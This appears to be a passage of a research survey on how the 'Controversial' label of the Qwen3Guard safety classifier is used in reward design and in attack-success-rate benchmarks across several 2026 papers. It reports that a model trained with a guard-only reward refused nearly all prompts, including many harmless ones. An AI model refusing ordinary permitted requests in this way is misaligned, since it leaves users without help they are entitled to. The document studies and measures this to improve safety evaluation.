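The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score from a second model, WorldPM:

| Response | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| unsafe reasoning or answer | the helpfulness score, but at most −10 |
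| refusal | the helpfulness score, but at most −5 |
| anything else | the helpfulness score |

Refusing is therefore better than giving an unsafe answer, and a safe answer of reasonable quality is better than refusing. The test used 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. To avoid rewarding and grading with the same judge, the team had two other models assess safety. These are the results without reasoning:

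| Model | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| with the guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| with the hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The guard-only model became safe by refusing nearly everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, the model refused at least about 135 of the 210 harmless ones, even if it refused every harmful one.

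The hybrid model usually wrote a safe answer. In one test, a user asked how a character in a thriller could make a relative's fall down the stairs look like an accident. The original model plotted the crime in detail. The hybrid model suggested working on the character's motives, the suspense and the aftermath, without giving a method. This kind of answer suits many prompts that a guard model would label "Controversial".

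It isn't clear whether the hybrid reward penalises "Controversial" responses, because its formula depends on whether a response "is unsafe" and the team never defines this condition. If it means "not labelled Safe", a "Controversial" answer with a helpfulness score of 3 earns −10, which would teach the model to avoid borderline answers. If it means "labelled Unsafe", the same answer earns 3, which would teach the model to write borderline answers whenever they are helpful.

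Neither result can be credited to the third label, because the two rewards differ in the helpfulness score and the penalty for refusing, and possibly in the mapping. A refusal would normally be "Safe" under both mappings, so a two-label guard model would probably also have taught the guard-only chatbot to refuse. Strict mapping may have added to the effect, since borderline but useful answers received no reward. To measure the label's contribution, the team would have to train the chatbot twice with otherwise identical rewards, counting "Controversial" as safe in one run and as unsafe in the other. A third run could give such answers an intermediate reward.

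### Which mapping do researchers use?

Researchers often use Qwen3Guard to judge whether AI models respond safely to harmful prompts. They typically report an attack success rate, the share of responses counted as unsafe, so they have to decide how to count responses labeled "Controversial".

The practice varies across five papers from 2026. *SalamahBench* tests Arabic language models. *CSSBench*, by Zhou, Yan and colleagues, tests small models on Chinese prompts with disguised wording. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* compares ways to protect a chatbot through its instructions. In *The Forgotten Shield*, Zhao, Mou and colleagues try to restore safety that models lose in medical training. Yang and colleagues test Qwen3Guard itself, as one of seven judges.

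| Paper | How it counts "Controversial" | Stated? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *SalamahBench* | both ways, with strict mapping for the main results | yes |
| Yang and colleagues | both ways | yes |
| Zhou and colleagues | as unsafe | yes |
| *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* | as unsafe | only through a formula |
| Zhao and colleagues | unknown | not in the main text |

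The choice can more than double the result. The *SalamahBench* team collected 49,620 responses from each of three Arabic models and published the counts:

| Model | "Unsafe" | "Controversial" | Attack success, strict | Attack success, loose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 2 | 760 | 1,431 | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Fanar 2 | 2,075 | 2,500 | 9.2% | 4.2% |
| Karnak 1 | 4,531 | 5,292 | 19.8% | 9.1% |

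The models rank in the same order under both mappings, so a comparison within one paper may hold under either one, but a comparison between papers may not. If one team tested Fanar 2 with strict mapping and another tested Karnak 1 with loose mapping, they would report 9.2% and 9.1%, and the two models would look equally safe. Under the same mapping, Karnak's rate is more than twice Fanar's.

These gaps are compatible with the Qwen team's own test on Arabic responses, where changing the mapping moved F1 by only 0.3 points. F1 can stay the same when correct and incorrect extra flags balance out. An attack success rate counts every extra flag, so it always rises under strict mapping if any responses are labeled "Controversial".

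*SalamahBench* offers a reason to prefer strict mapping. People labelled 1,440 of the responses, and Qwen3Guard's strict verdicts matched their labels 84.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Llama Guard 4. *SalamahBench* deliberately used a sample in which about half the responses had been flagged by at least one guard model, so accuracy on ordinary responses could be quite different. The same labels could also show what share of the "Controversial" responses people considered unsafe, which an evaluator needs to know to choose a mapping.

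Strict mapping can also count a refusal as a successful attack. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* reports that the reasoning model Pangu-Embedded-7B-Think refused 86.2% of harmful requests, but that Qwen3Guard labeled only 75.0% of its responses "Safe". So at least 11% of the responses were refusals that Qwen3Guard didn't label "Safe". Some may have revealed something harmful before refusing, and others may have been labeled "Controversial". The published rates don't separate these two cases.

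Results for single topics may be even more sensitive. Zhou and colleagues found attack success rates for Qwen3-8B of 76% on adult content and 5% on privacy. Operators disagree about adult content more than about most topics, so many of those responses could be "Controversial" and acceptable on some platforms, but a reader can't tell without the counts for each label.

Zhao and colleagues report such large improvements that the mapping probably doesn't affect their main conclusion. On one benchmark, their method raised the share of safe responses from a medical model from 47.5% to 90.5%. The mapping matters more when comparing the 90.5% with a score from another paper. Readers could calculate both rates if the paper published the number of "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe" responses.

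### Do newer systems keep three labels?

Some developers still define the middle label, but their models don't return it. Astroware's *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, a 2026 guard model based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, comes with a description of all three of Qwen's labels. But the model returns only a probability that a prompt is harmful, and the sample code applies a threshold of 0.5. As with NVIDIA's later models, the operator can't see which prompts would have been labeled "Controversial".

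Astroware reports an average F1 of 86.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the original Qwen3Guard. It doesn't say which mapping it used for the original, but on most of the benchmarks the scores closely match the Qwen team's results under loose mapping. The largest improvement is on Aegis, where F1 rises from 72.4 to 76.7. An operator with a policy like Aegis's would do better to keep the original model and switch it to strict mapping, since the Qwen team's scores on Aegis are 76.3 under loose mapping and 90.8 under strict mapping.

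Some other recent work keeps the third label. Yang and colleagues label some responses in their dataset "disputed" and leave them out when they score judges. But a judge can still call other responses "disputed", and its score depends on whether those verdicts are counted as safe or unsafe. *EduZone*'s guard for schools also keeps three labels. *SalamahBench* asked Arabic chatbots to judge their own responses, with "Controversial" among the options. But it discarded the severity levels of the prompts it imported from LinguaSafe, a multilingual dataset, because the benchmark needed a simple division into safe and unsafe.

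Some guards for AI agents and assistants, including *SAFETY SENTRY*'s and the one that He and colleagues built, replace the middle label with an action, such as asking or warning. The developer then has to decide during training what should happen to a doubtful case, and annotators can check whether the guard chose the right action.
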